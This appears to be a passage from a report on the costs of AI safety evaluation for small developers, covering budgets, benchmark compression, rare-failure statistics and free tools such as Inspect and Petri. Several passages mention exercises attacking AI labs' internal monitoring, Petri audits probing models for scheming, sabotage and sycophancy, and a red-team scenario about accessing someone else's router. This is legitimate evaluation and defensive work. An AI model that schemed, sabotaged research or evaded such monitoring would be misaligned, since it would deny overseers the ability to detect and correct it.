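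Human baselines can cost far more than the model runs they help to interpret. METR's RE-Bench compares AI agents with 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. Those attempts took at most 568 hours, which would cost $85,200 at $150 an hour. The GPU time for one agent to attempt the seven tasks costs $140 to $840. AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, or about $3,000 of labour per attempt at the same rate.

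Longer tasks make human baselines more expensive. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing some tasks that would take people weeks. Having three experts spend two weeks each on one such task would cost $36,000. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, and the cost of baselines may be part of the reason.

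Evaluators can estimate human effort instead. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR interviewed two leading contributors to a project that speeds up AI training, and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. METR calls the number very uncertain. A small developer that runs the same tasks can use a published baseline instead of paying for its own.

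A biological-uplift trial has no such shortcut, because it measures whether a particular model helps people with dangerous biological work. One group gets the model, another does without, and the evaluator compares their success rates. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 20% succeed without the model and 40% with it, each group needs about 80 people. Suppose each participant works for 16 hours at $50 an hour. The participants then cost $128,000, before any laboratory, supervision or expert grading. If the model raises success only to 30%, each group needs about 290 people and the cost rises to $464,000. A small effect is therefore much more expensive to find than a large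 one, although a small effect could still matter if enough people used the model.

### A budget for the ten-person company

Suppose the ten-person company wants to test its fine-tuned model before release. It starts with free public tests, then runs repeated agent tests, and finally hires outside experts. All labour in the table costs $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed. Two exercises on METR's list of its work give a rough idea of how long the outside testing would take. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's.

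| Level and item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Free automated tests** | | |
| Running the model | 20 H100-hours at $2.50 | $50 |
| Judge model | 5,000 answers, each 1,500 tokens in and 100 out, at Claude Opus 4.1's prices | $150 |
| Checking the judge | 200 answers at 3 minutes each: 10 hours | $1,500 |
| Setup and report | 30 hours | $4,500 |
| *Subtotal* | | *$6,200* |
| **Agent tests with repeats** | | |
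| Rollouts | 50 tasks, 8 repeats, 2 scaffolds, plus 400 for tuning: 1,200 at $1.84 | $2,208 |
| Servers | A guess | $500 |
| Building a sealed network | 80 hours | $12,000 |
| Tuning prompts and tools | 40 hours | $6,000 |
| Reading logs | 40 logs at 30 minutes each: 20 hours | $3,000 |
| *Subtotal* | | *$23,708* |
| **Outside expert testing** | | |
| Two testers | Three weeks each: 240 hours | $36,000 |
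| Model credits for the testers | A guess | $5,000 |
| Company staff who support them | 40 hours | $6,000 |
| Retest after repairs | 40 hours | $6,000 |
| *Subtotal* | | *$53,000* |
| **Total** | 500 hours of labour | **$82,908** |

Only the hourly rate, the GPU and token prices, the average cost of a rollout and the three-week exercises come from records. The number of answers, tasks and logs, the remaining hours, and a small company's ability to hire outside testers for $150 an hour are assumptions. If the testers charged $300 an hour, the last level would cost $95,000.

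Running even the free tests costs $6,200, almost all of it for the time someone spends installing them, checking the judge and understanding the results. An engineer who already knows the software might need much less time. The company could also skip the human check, but then it wouldn't know whether the judge was reliable.

Outside testing could cost far more than the table allows. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Apollo Research, a safety evaluation organisation, is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months to carry out an assessment. At 40 hours a week and the same hourly rate, their labour would cost about $620,000. The ten-person company does not need anything so thorough for its fine-tune, but a challenger with a near-frontier model and a small budget might.

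The table also leaves out zero-days, new human baselines and uplift trials. A single zero-day would bring the total to between $133,000 and $183,000.

### Whether falling prices solve the problem

There is good evidence that running the models will become much cheaper. Small models are already cheap to test. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis paid $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 on seven popular benchmarks, but $141 for the smaller o1-mini. It paid $109 for GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning before it answers.

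The price of a given ability also falls quickly. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* reports that the price of running a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the case. Even at the 9-fold rate, developers could repeat a $40,000 exercise on models of the same ability for about $4,400 after one year and about $500 after two. Cottier warns that the trend may not continue at this pace.

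These price falls would reduce the ten-person company's budget only slightly, though. Running models, including the judge and the testers' credits, accounts for only $7,408 of it. A ninefold fall in price would save about $6,600, or 8% of the total. If models were free to run, the company would still pay $75,500.

Tokens take a larger share of the budget for a challenger with an expensive model. At $32 per rollout, the price of the most expensive coding runs, the agent tests would use $38,400 of tokens and the whole budget would be about $119,000. A ninefold fall in token prices would then save almost a third of the budget, but the tests would still need the same 500 hours of labour.

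Judge models can become the main running cost when the tested model is small. If an agent ran for a hundredth of o1's price on PaperBench, its tokens would cost $80 instead of $8,000. Grading would still cost $1,320, raising its share of the combined bill from 14% to 94%. Judge models are also getting cheaper, so this problem should fade unless newer tests need newer judges.

Setup costs are a more lasting disadvantage for a company with few products. In the budget, installing tests, building the network and tuning the agent account for $23,236 of the cost of the first two levels. If the company could reuse all of that work, testing its next version would cost $6,672. A developer that released ten versions would then pay about $9,000 for each, while one with a single release would pay $29,900. Perfect reuse is a generous assumption, since a new version usually needs some new tuning.

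Falling token prices also help attackers. If prices fall tenfold, somebody with $1,000 can make ten times as many attempts to misuse a model. A developer that repeats its earlier number of test attempts will spend a tenth as much on tokens. But to find out what a $1,000 attacker could achieve, it still has to spend about $1,000 on tokens, and it may have more logs to read afterwards.

The cost of testing models near the frontier may be rising. Cottier argues that reasoning models keep improving as testers spend more on running them, so a thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. METR measures how long a task AI can complete, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks it quite plausible that the cost of the best performance on this measure has grown exponentially, despite large gains in efficiency. Over seven years, the leading models' parameter count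 grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. A developer a year or two behind the frontier can benefit from falling prices, but a challenger trying to catch up has to pay for the longer tests.

Falling prices could help more if AI took over the work that people now do. The budget contains 220 hours for the company's own staff. If cheap agents halved those hours by installing software, building the network and reading logs, the company would save $16,500, more than twice what it would save if running models became free. But the Hugging Face investigation relied on agents to read the transcripts and found the agents often unreliable. Mistakes in a sealed network can also be expensive, so somebody competent would still have to check the work.

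The 280 hours of outside testing are harder to cut, because the company is partly paying for a judgment that other people will trust. It also can't count on finding outside testers at a price it can afford. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite ample funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A ten-person company would be competing for the same people.

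## Experiments on making tests cheaper

A developer can also save money by asking fewer questions. Most benchmarks contain far more questions than are needed to tell which of two models is better, because models that get one question right mostly get similar ones right too. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to cut some benchmarks to a hundredth of their size or less. But they have designed nearly all of these methods to preserve a benchmark's ranking of models, and a safety tester often wants to know whether a model ever does something terrible.

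### How a shorter test works

Many of these methods use item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams such as the SAT. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 2, the chance is 88% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 12% if it is one unit below. In a safety test, a correct answer is a safe one, and θ measures how safely the model behaves.

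The Fisher information a question provides about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of passing. For a model with θ = 1, a question with a = 2 and b = 1 provides 1 unit of information. An equally sharp but much easier question, with b = −2, provides only 0.01, because the model passes it 99.8% of the time. The uncertainty in θ is one over the square root of the total information, so estimating θ to within about 0.2 takes 25 of the well-matched questions or about 2,500 of the easy ones.

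The values of a and b come from the results of models already run on the whole test, so somebody has to pay for many full runs first, and the savings go to whoever tests models afterwards.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied the scores of 37 models on Stanford's HELM, which had 65,000 examples divided among 16 core scenarios. They redrew the examples at random 1,000 times and found that the ranking hardly changed when they used a tenth of them. They then designed a procedure that gives every model a rough test, then tests only those near the top more thoroughly. This cut computation by a factor of up to 200, with small changes in rank.

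Dropping whole scenarios worked much worse than asking fewer questions in each. A different but equally sensible choice of scenarios would quite likely have produced a different ranking and a different winner. A developer trimming a safety suite should therefore keep testing for every danger but ask fewer questions about each. Even the full benchmark could not reliably separate models ranked next to each other, so a one-place lead means very little.

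In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to predict scores as well as ranks. They had results for 395 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. They used three quarters of the models to pick 100 questions, then predicted the other models' full scores from their answers to those questions. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by no more than 4 points for all but one very weak model.

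They also tested 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, and questions chosen with item response theory worked almost as well on these. That is encouraging for the ten-person company, whose fine-tuned model is also specialised. But they expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions and passes complicated ones, and a fine-tuned model with damaged safeguards could well do that.

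A fixed short test still wastes questions on models much stronger or weaker than average. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) instead choose each question based on the model's answers so far, as some computerised exams do. They calibrated the method on 102 models and tested it on six others at many stages of training. On MMLU, its scores were steadier than those from random selection using fifty times as many questions, and they better predicted the model's rank on a related benchmark. The method also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a set of 100, compared with 0.75 under random selection.

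The method works less well for a model stronger than all those used for calibration. It assigns the same difficulty to every question that no earlier model could answer, and the new model soon gets only those questions. A challenger near the frontier would quickly have this problem. *Zipbench* (2026) compares several compression methods on models whose accuracy is outside the range used to build the short test. The best three methods missed the full score by 3 to 4 points on average, and the others by 9 to 22. An error of 3 points is tolerable when models score around 60%, but it is too large to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

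### Agent tests shrink much less

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and proposed keeping only the tasks that agents have passed between 30% and 70% of the time. This removes 44 to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of a test by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. In its accounting on Hugging Face, EvalEval reports a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks, compared with 100 to 200 for ordinary question sets. It finds almost no savings for tests in which the agent has to train a model.

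With the best selection method for each benchmark, a short test put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even when their scaffold was new. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse, accounting for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest setting but only 54% in the hardest. Ndzomga therefore advises developers against using the rule for claims about absolute ability.

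The rule removes the hardest tasks because they add mostly noise to a ranking, but in a test of dangerous abilities those may be the tasks that matter. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten rollouts, and the rule would remove that task if other agents had a similar record on it.

The rule also offers little to a company with one model, because the rule requires pass rates from at least five to ten agents that have taken the whole test. At the average of $1.84 per rollout, running ten agents once through 50 tasks costs $920, and each later agent saves $40 to $64. The company would have to test at least 15 more agents before its savings exceeded the initial cost. It would do better to use somebody else's pass rates, but most benchmark operators do not publish results for each task. Ndzomga asks them to release a single file with one row for each agent and task, which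 would cost them almost nothing.

### Short safety tests

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same ideas to six safety benchmarks, with results for 29 to 82 models on each. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated on the rest, and checked how few questions would rank the ten in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when unrelated.

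| Benchmark | Questions in full | Adaptive questions needed for agreement of 0.90 | Agreement with as many random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

On two of the six benchmarks, the question-selection method was no better than choosing questions at random. On SafetyBench it was clearly worse, since about 556 random questions were enough.

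AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and six questions can test only a few of them, so a model could be dangerously helpful in all the others and keep its place in the ranking. For their fixed short tests, the researchers also discarded questions on which the models barely differed. That is sensible for ranking, but a carelessly fine-tuned model may fail a question that every earlier model handled safely. The researchers acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse harmful requests and still follow malicious instructions planted in its input. They also tested only single answers, not agents.

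In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) directly checked whether shortened tests still identify high-risk models. They wrote 120 episodes in which an agent has to handle stored information, covering five kinds of failure, such as leaking one user's data to another. They ran five small models through all the episodes, then cut the test to a fifth of its length. Shortened tests made of randomly chosen episodes identified 60% of the high-risk models on average. Those with the same number of episodes for each kind of failure identified only about 35%, perhaps because they had fewer than five of each kind. Those that favoured episodes on which the models' results differed identified all the high-risk models.

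Five models are too few to prove much, and the selection relied on results from those same models. "High-risk" means only the bottom two of the five by pass rate, so even this experiment is about ranking. It shows most clearly that an average can hide poor results on one type of test. The smallest model scored 78% overall but passed only one of the 24 leakage episodes, although the scoring counted refusals as failures.

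### Ruling out rare failures

Preserving a ranking does not help much with very rare failures. If one model fails once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 100,000, both will usually score 100% on a 100-question test, however well somebody chose the questions.

If a model fails in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A developer that sees no failures in 100 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 1%.

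| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Cost at 1 cent per prompt | Cost at $1.84 per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 100 | $1 | $184 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $5,520 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $55,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $30,000 | $5.5 million |

The prompt prices don't include scoring. The judge model in the ten-person company's budget costs 3 cents per answer, which would add $900 for 30,000 answers. A single failure would also raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need some 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

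The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 300 prompts 100 times each produces 30,000 answers, but if the failure depends on the prompt, the developer has tested only 300 cases. It can then say only that fewer than 1% of prompts trigger the failure. The problem is worse for agents, since most agent benchmarks have only dozens or hundreds of tasks.

How low the bound needs to be depends partly on how many people use the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen 2,500 times a day. A company whose product answers 1,000 questions a day would see it about once every three years. So a small developer can reasonably settle for a looser bound, at least for failures that harm one user at a time.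 But if it publishes the weights, it won't know how many people will use the model.

### Searching for failures

Developers can search for prompts that cause failures, as attackers do, instead of testing random ones. If a search method raises the chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per attempt, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding a failure. The rollouts then cost $552 instead of $55,200. A single failure disproves a claim that the model never does something, and it gives the engineers something to fix.

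However, it does not show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use. If none of the 300 attempts produces the failure, the developer has learned only that this search succeeds less than about 1% of the time, and someone with a better search might succeed every time.

Importance sampling is meant to turn a search for misbehavior into an estimate of how often the model misbehaves. The tester samples answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer to correct for the alteration. The weight is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

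Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 times, while the altered one does so half the time. If the alteration makes every harmful answer 5,000 times more likely, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. A hundred samples from the altered model would contain about 50 harmful answers, giving an estimated rate of 50 × 1/5,000 ÷ 100, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. This estimate would typically be off by about 10%, and random sampling from the real model would need a million answers to be as accurate.

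Real alterations are never this even. If the altered model rarely produces some type of harmful answer that the real model does give, the few that appear have very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. If it never produces that type, the estimate is too low and nothing in the data shows it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which uses the method to estimate the risk from a fixed query, notes that sampling from the ideal altered model is generally intractable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) proposes adjusting the model's own parameters towards misbehaviour while monitoring the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative. A low effective sample size is a useful sign of uneven weights, but the measure cannot detect that a type of answer is missing from the sample.

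In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on small models and found that it beat both random sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal signals. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in models of one to four layers. For the rarest outputs, searching through inputs often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. Another method tended to overestimate, which they suggest may be the better error in an audit for catastrophic risk.

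Liu and colleagues avoid altering the model. Their method starts many answers at once, periodically copies the unfinished ones that seem to be heading for trouble and drops some of the rest, using weights to keep the estimate unbiased. They tried it on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best versions used the model's internal representations to guide the copying and were about twice as efficient as random sampling, but the method was less than half as efficient as random sampling when guided by a toxicity score alone. Even the best versions fell far short of the ten-thousandfold saving in the ideal example.

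The results on a larger model were better, but the failures there were less rare. For three types of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the true failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%. With 1,024 samples, Liu and colleagues' average estimates came within 14 to 26% of those from 10,000 random samples, while the best competing method was off by 31 to 100%. Their method is also less affected when the definition of harm changes after sampling, which probably matters to developers whose safety policies change every few months. In another story experiment, they widened the definition of toxicity after sampling, and two methods tuned to the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

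The most efficient versions need white-box access, which a start-up building on a closed model usually lacks. Someone on the team would also need to understand the method well enough to notice when it goes wrong. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as still in its infancy, and a small company would be rash to base a release decision on the method.

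*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each query in a modest test set is to draw out the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the far larger number a deployed model will receive. This needs no search, but it assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. A company about to launch its first product has no past queries, and attackers will not ask typical questions.

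### Which savings a smaller developer can use

The biggest savings are on tests that were already cheap. The six benchmarks in Spagliardi and colleagues' study contain 19,902 questions. The ten-person company could run them all on its model for about $200, at a cent each, and judging the 7,194 answers that are not multiple-choice would cost about $216. A well-chosen subset would save it at most $416, which is less than three hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. The company should run the full sets on a model it is about to release.

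Short tests are more useful during development, when engineers may compare dozens of versions and want to drop the bad ones quickly. If the gap between two versions is wide and the subset covers every danger the company cares about, a short test supports the claim that one version did better than the other on a given benchmark, but not that it is safe.

Testing a chatbot on random prompts is a cheap way to rule out common failures. A company could start with 100 prompts, which have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure if the model fails on 3% of such prompts, and go on to 3,000 or 30,000 only if the model passes. Rejecting a bad model then costs very little. If the larger run also produces no failures, the company can publish an upper bound on the failure rate, as long as it describes the prompts and states that the bound covers only similar ones. The judge must also be good at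 spotting failures. If it misses one in five, the true bound is a quarter higher.

The company can afford much less testing of agents. Its budget allows eight attempts at each task with each scaffold, and eight failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so they are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Neither removing tasks of middling difficulty nor keeping only those tasks, as Ndzomga's filter does, would help. The company would do better to choose the few hardest tasks relevant to the threat it is testing for, repeat them many more times, and spend the rest of the budget on people or programs that look for failures. It can then report what they tried and what they found, but not a failure rate.

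If the company repairs its model after a bad result, it also needs new prompts for the final count. The repair may have fixed little beyond the model's answers to the old prompts, so 30,000 clean answers to those prompts would be almost no evidence of how it responds to others.

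## Case histories of free testing software and shared benchmarks

A developer can download most of the software for a safety test for free and without asking permission. The tools differ in what else the developer has to supply and in how likely they are to still be maintained in a few years.

### Inspect and its library of tests

UK AISI published its evaluation harness, Inspect, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the code. According to its guide, Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers and also runs open-weight models on the user's machines. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made tests.

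The library itself needs little hardware. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends 100 GB of free disk space. Most tests need only half a gigabyte of memory, although a few need up to 32 GB. The model being tested needs its own hardware, so a company with a fine-tuned model may have to rent a GPU.

Testing agents at scale also requires somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, and computers to host large models. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* introduces a free guide to building all this, with code where AISI could publish it, because every team that attempted serious evaluation had been starting from scratch. A small company can copy the designs, but it still needs people to build and run the systems.

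Specialist evaluators save a lot of work by using Inspect. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework when it switched, after a three-month trial. METR has built its own cloud platform on Inspect.

There is much less evidence that small developers use the library, though they may well do so without telling anyone. In 2025 its maintainers asked for donations and published every statement of support they had received. Of the eight statements, five came from AISI staff and three from people who had contributed code, and none was about a company testing its own model. The maintainers also gathered complaints mainly from the institutes, specialist evaluators and universities, so the library probably improves fastest for those groups.

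Arcadia Impact's appeal, *Inspect Evals*, shows how little money the library had. Arcadia Impact, which managed the library under contract, expected £53,000 from AISI for September to November 2025. It had asked for enough to double its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3, but AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to include 20% VAT in the contract reduced the staff to 1.2. The maintainers estimated that replying promptly to bug reports and code submissions took at least 68 hours of engineering, presumably per week, and they expected to have fewer than 45.

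Users were already finding faults. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for instance because a tool was badly configured. A new version of one Hugging Face library stopped some tests from working. Staff at the government institutes told the maintainers that they had to check the tests themselves before trusting them. A company without the expertise to do this might accept the scores unchecked.

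Individual grant-makers gave Arcadia Impact the $50,000 it wanted. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, thought a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions. With the donation, three months of work by about three full-time staff cost £90,000. At that rate, a year of work on the library, which anyone can use, would cost just under $490,000, roughly six times the ten-person company's testing budget.

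Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library and accepts code only from pre-approved contributors. Anyone else can report a fault or list their own test in a public register. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the maintainers' quality checks on these outside tests as "fairly minimal". Such light checks keep the register open to everyone, but they leave small developers to work out which tests are good.

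### EleutherAI's harness

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that began as an online community of volunteers. Its Language Model Evaluation Harness is free, like Inspect, but older, and people mainly use it for fixed sets of questions. On a multiple-choice question, the harness usually calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. This needs no judge model, so the user mainly supplies the model being tested and computing power.

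The method requires access to the model's probabilities. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can calculate them, but many paid services do not provide them. A start-up building on a closed model may therefore be unable to run the test in the same way.

Hugging Face used the harness for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of open-weight models at no charge to the people who submitted them. Many were fine-tunes by individuals or small teams. This may be the clearest case so far of small developers having their models tested on the same terms as large ones. However, the leaderboard mostly measured knowledge and reasoning, and Hugging Face closed it in 2025. The harness includes some safety-related tests, such as WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons, but a WMDP score cannot show whether a model would refuse to help somebody make one.

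Even these cheap tests become expensive when a developer repeats them throughout training. EleutherAI released 154 saved versions of each of the 16 models in its Pythia series, or 2,464 in all. EvalEval's accounting on Hugging Face cites a finding that testing so many versions can cost more than the original training.

### Petri and Bloom

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to test another. The user writes a short description of a situation, and an auditor model turns it into a conversation with the model being tested, called the target. Unlike a fixed list of questions, the auditor can follow up on an evasive answer. A judge model then scores the conversation.

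Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the process with a scenario about a person entering a manic episode. The auditor first writes the target's standing instructions and an opening message, perhaps posing as someone who has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings account and drive to Nevada. After each reply, the auditor decides what to send next. It can also give the target imaginary tools and make up their results, so no real code runs.

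The auditor can also rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try a different version. If the target urges the person to talk to somebody they trust, for example, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings and ask for help planning a spontaneous road trip. The target has no access to the abandoned conversation, but the auditor can compare the two. If the target now helps without hesitation, it may have been reacting only to the most alarming detail.

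At the end, the judge reads the whole transcript and gives scores from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, with written reasons that cite particular messages. In an illustrative judgment of the manic example, the target scores 6 for sycophancy because it helped after the auditor softened the request. Not everyone would call that a failure, so users need to read the judge's reasons as well as its scores. The judge also rates the audit itself, including whether the scenario was realistic and whether the auditor got stuck in a loop.

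Bloom, a companion tool, tests one behaviour at a time. The user describes the behaviour or picks one of 20 ready-made descriptions, and a model writes varied scenarios to test for it. Anthropic created tests of four behaviours in only a few days and ran them on 16 frontier models. But users who start from different descriptions get different tests. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* therefore asks users to publish their full starting configuration with their scores.

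Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has relied on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Neither lacks money or expertise. A smaller developer can get the software for free but must still pay to run at least two other models, an auditor and a judge. Meridian Labs, which now maintains Petri, advises users in *Running Audits* to choose the strongest judge they can get, and blames weak auditors for most disappointing audits.

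### AILuminate and Singapore's tools

Jay, who heads technology and standards for Inspect Evals, suggests that people consider before publishing a test whether they would mind AI companies training on it. MLCommons, an industry consortium, limits contamination in its AILuminate benchmark by publishing only some of the questions.

The English version that MLCommons launched in December 2024 had 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons set aside half for practice and kept the other half hidden for official tests. Anyone can download a sample of 1,200 practice prompts and run them with free software. To get an official result, a developer has to let MLCommons test the model on the hidden prompts, and a group of specially tuned models judges the responses. A model that scores well in practice may still score poorly on the official test, because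 both the prompts and the judges may differ.

The official grades run from Poor to Excellent. A model is graded Excellent if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. The other grades compare the model with a reference built from open-weight models. If 2% of the reference's answers broke the rules, a model would be graded Very Good with a rate below 1%, Good from 1% to 3%, Fair from 3% to 6%, and Poor above that. A model graded Good could therefore be somewhat worse than the reference, which a buyer might not expect.

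An official grade from MLCommons could be worth more to a small developer than the prompts, because it comes from a third party. Access to grades would be non-exclusive if MLCommons offered them to everyone at the same price and with the same wait. Most of the models in the first published round came from large companies, but one came from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

Singapore's government set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among its leading members. In 2024 the foundation released Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that combines benchmarks and red-teaming. Its web interface should suit teams that prefer not to use a command line. The user still has to provide access to the model being tested, and a judge for open-ended answers.

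The foundation has also tried to help with the shortage of testers. In 2025 its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pairs tested finished applications in their actual settings, so the pilot shows little about testing a new model for dangerous abilities. Participants often had to create suitable test data because they had none, and they recommended using judge models with skill and caution. A pairing scheme like this gives a small company access to specialist testers, which free software does not provide, but the pilot reached only 17 organisations. Singapore has since followed it with a continuing programme.

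### Testing one model with free tools

The ten-person company could use several of these tools on its model for network administrators. Inspect and EleutherAI's harness are both free to install. The company would rent a GPU to run the model, then choose from the hundreds of available tests. Choosing is the first step that requires safety expertise, because most of the tests measure general ability and only some are relevant to cyber misuse.

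Scoring the multiple-choice tests is automatic. Answers to the AILuminate practice prompts have to be judged, and the company can use a free model trained to recognise harmful ones. But such a model might misclassify ordinary network administration as an attack, since both can involve scanning a network for open ports, so somebody who understands the difference has to mark a sample by hand.

Next, the company uses Petri. The built-in scenarios cover general problems such as sycophancy, so the company writes ten of its own. In one, the auditor pretends to be locked out of a router and gradually reveals that the router belongs to somebody else. Anthropic notes that the instructions for a scenario can specify which tools the auditor should use at each step. Writing good instructions requires somebody who knows how attackers behave.

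The company also has to pay for the auditor and the judge. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a full default audit as more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each, which takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend". Suppose each scenario runs for all 30 turns, each turn adds 1,000 tokens, and the auditor rereads the whole conversation every turn. The auditor then reads 465,000 tokens per scenario, or about 79 million for the audit. That costs roughly $1,200 at Claude Opus 4.1's input price, before discounts for repeated text or charges for output. The judge reads each finished transcript once, which adds only about $77. Limiting conversations to 15 turns would cut the auditor's input cost to about $300, but the audit would miss any problem that only appears later.

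Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, so being able to pay for testing may not be enough. A frontier developer can use its own models as auditor and judge, but a ten-person company using an outside provider should probably ask that provider before it starts.

To interpret the scores, the company needs to audit the original model as well as its fine-tune, with the same judge and scoring rules, which doubles the bill. Meridian Labs recommends comparing runs instead of relying on absolute scores, because judges are not perfectly calibrated. Before comparing the results, the company should discard conversations in which the auditor failed, since a low score for bad behaviour may only mean that the auditor never tested for it.

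Somebody also has to read the transcripts. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports on 160 audits that looked for signs that a model was scheming against its users. Petri's judge and several rounds of other AI agents filtered the transcripts, but the researchers still had to read some, and the paper acknowledges that the filters may have discarded real cases. At half an hour each, reading all 170 transcripts from one default audit would take 85 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost $12,750, over ten times the auditor's bill.

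With Petri, the company doesn't have to pay for a sealed network, because the auditor simulates what the tools return. This also means Petri can show that the model would try to attack a network, but not that the attack would work. To test whether it would work, the company needs to run real agent tests in Inspect, in a sealed environment.

A start-up that builds on a closed model has an extra problem, because the model may behave differently in a finished product. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two free benchmarks to ChatGPT. They asked each question three times through both the chat window and the paid service for programmers, with and without web search. With search off, the chat window was slightly less accurate on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and in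 some conditions the answers to as many as 21% of the questions changed between repeats. They tested only one model, without a user account, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Still, a start-up should test its product with the settings its customers will use. Dish, an add-on for Petri, runs tests with a product's real instructions and surrounding software.

None of these tools supplies an outside evaluator, although they do let the company publish its settings and transcripts for others to check.

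### Languages and media

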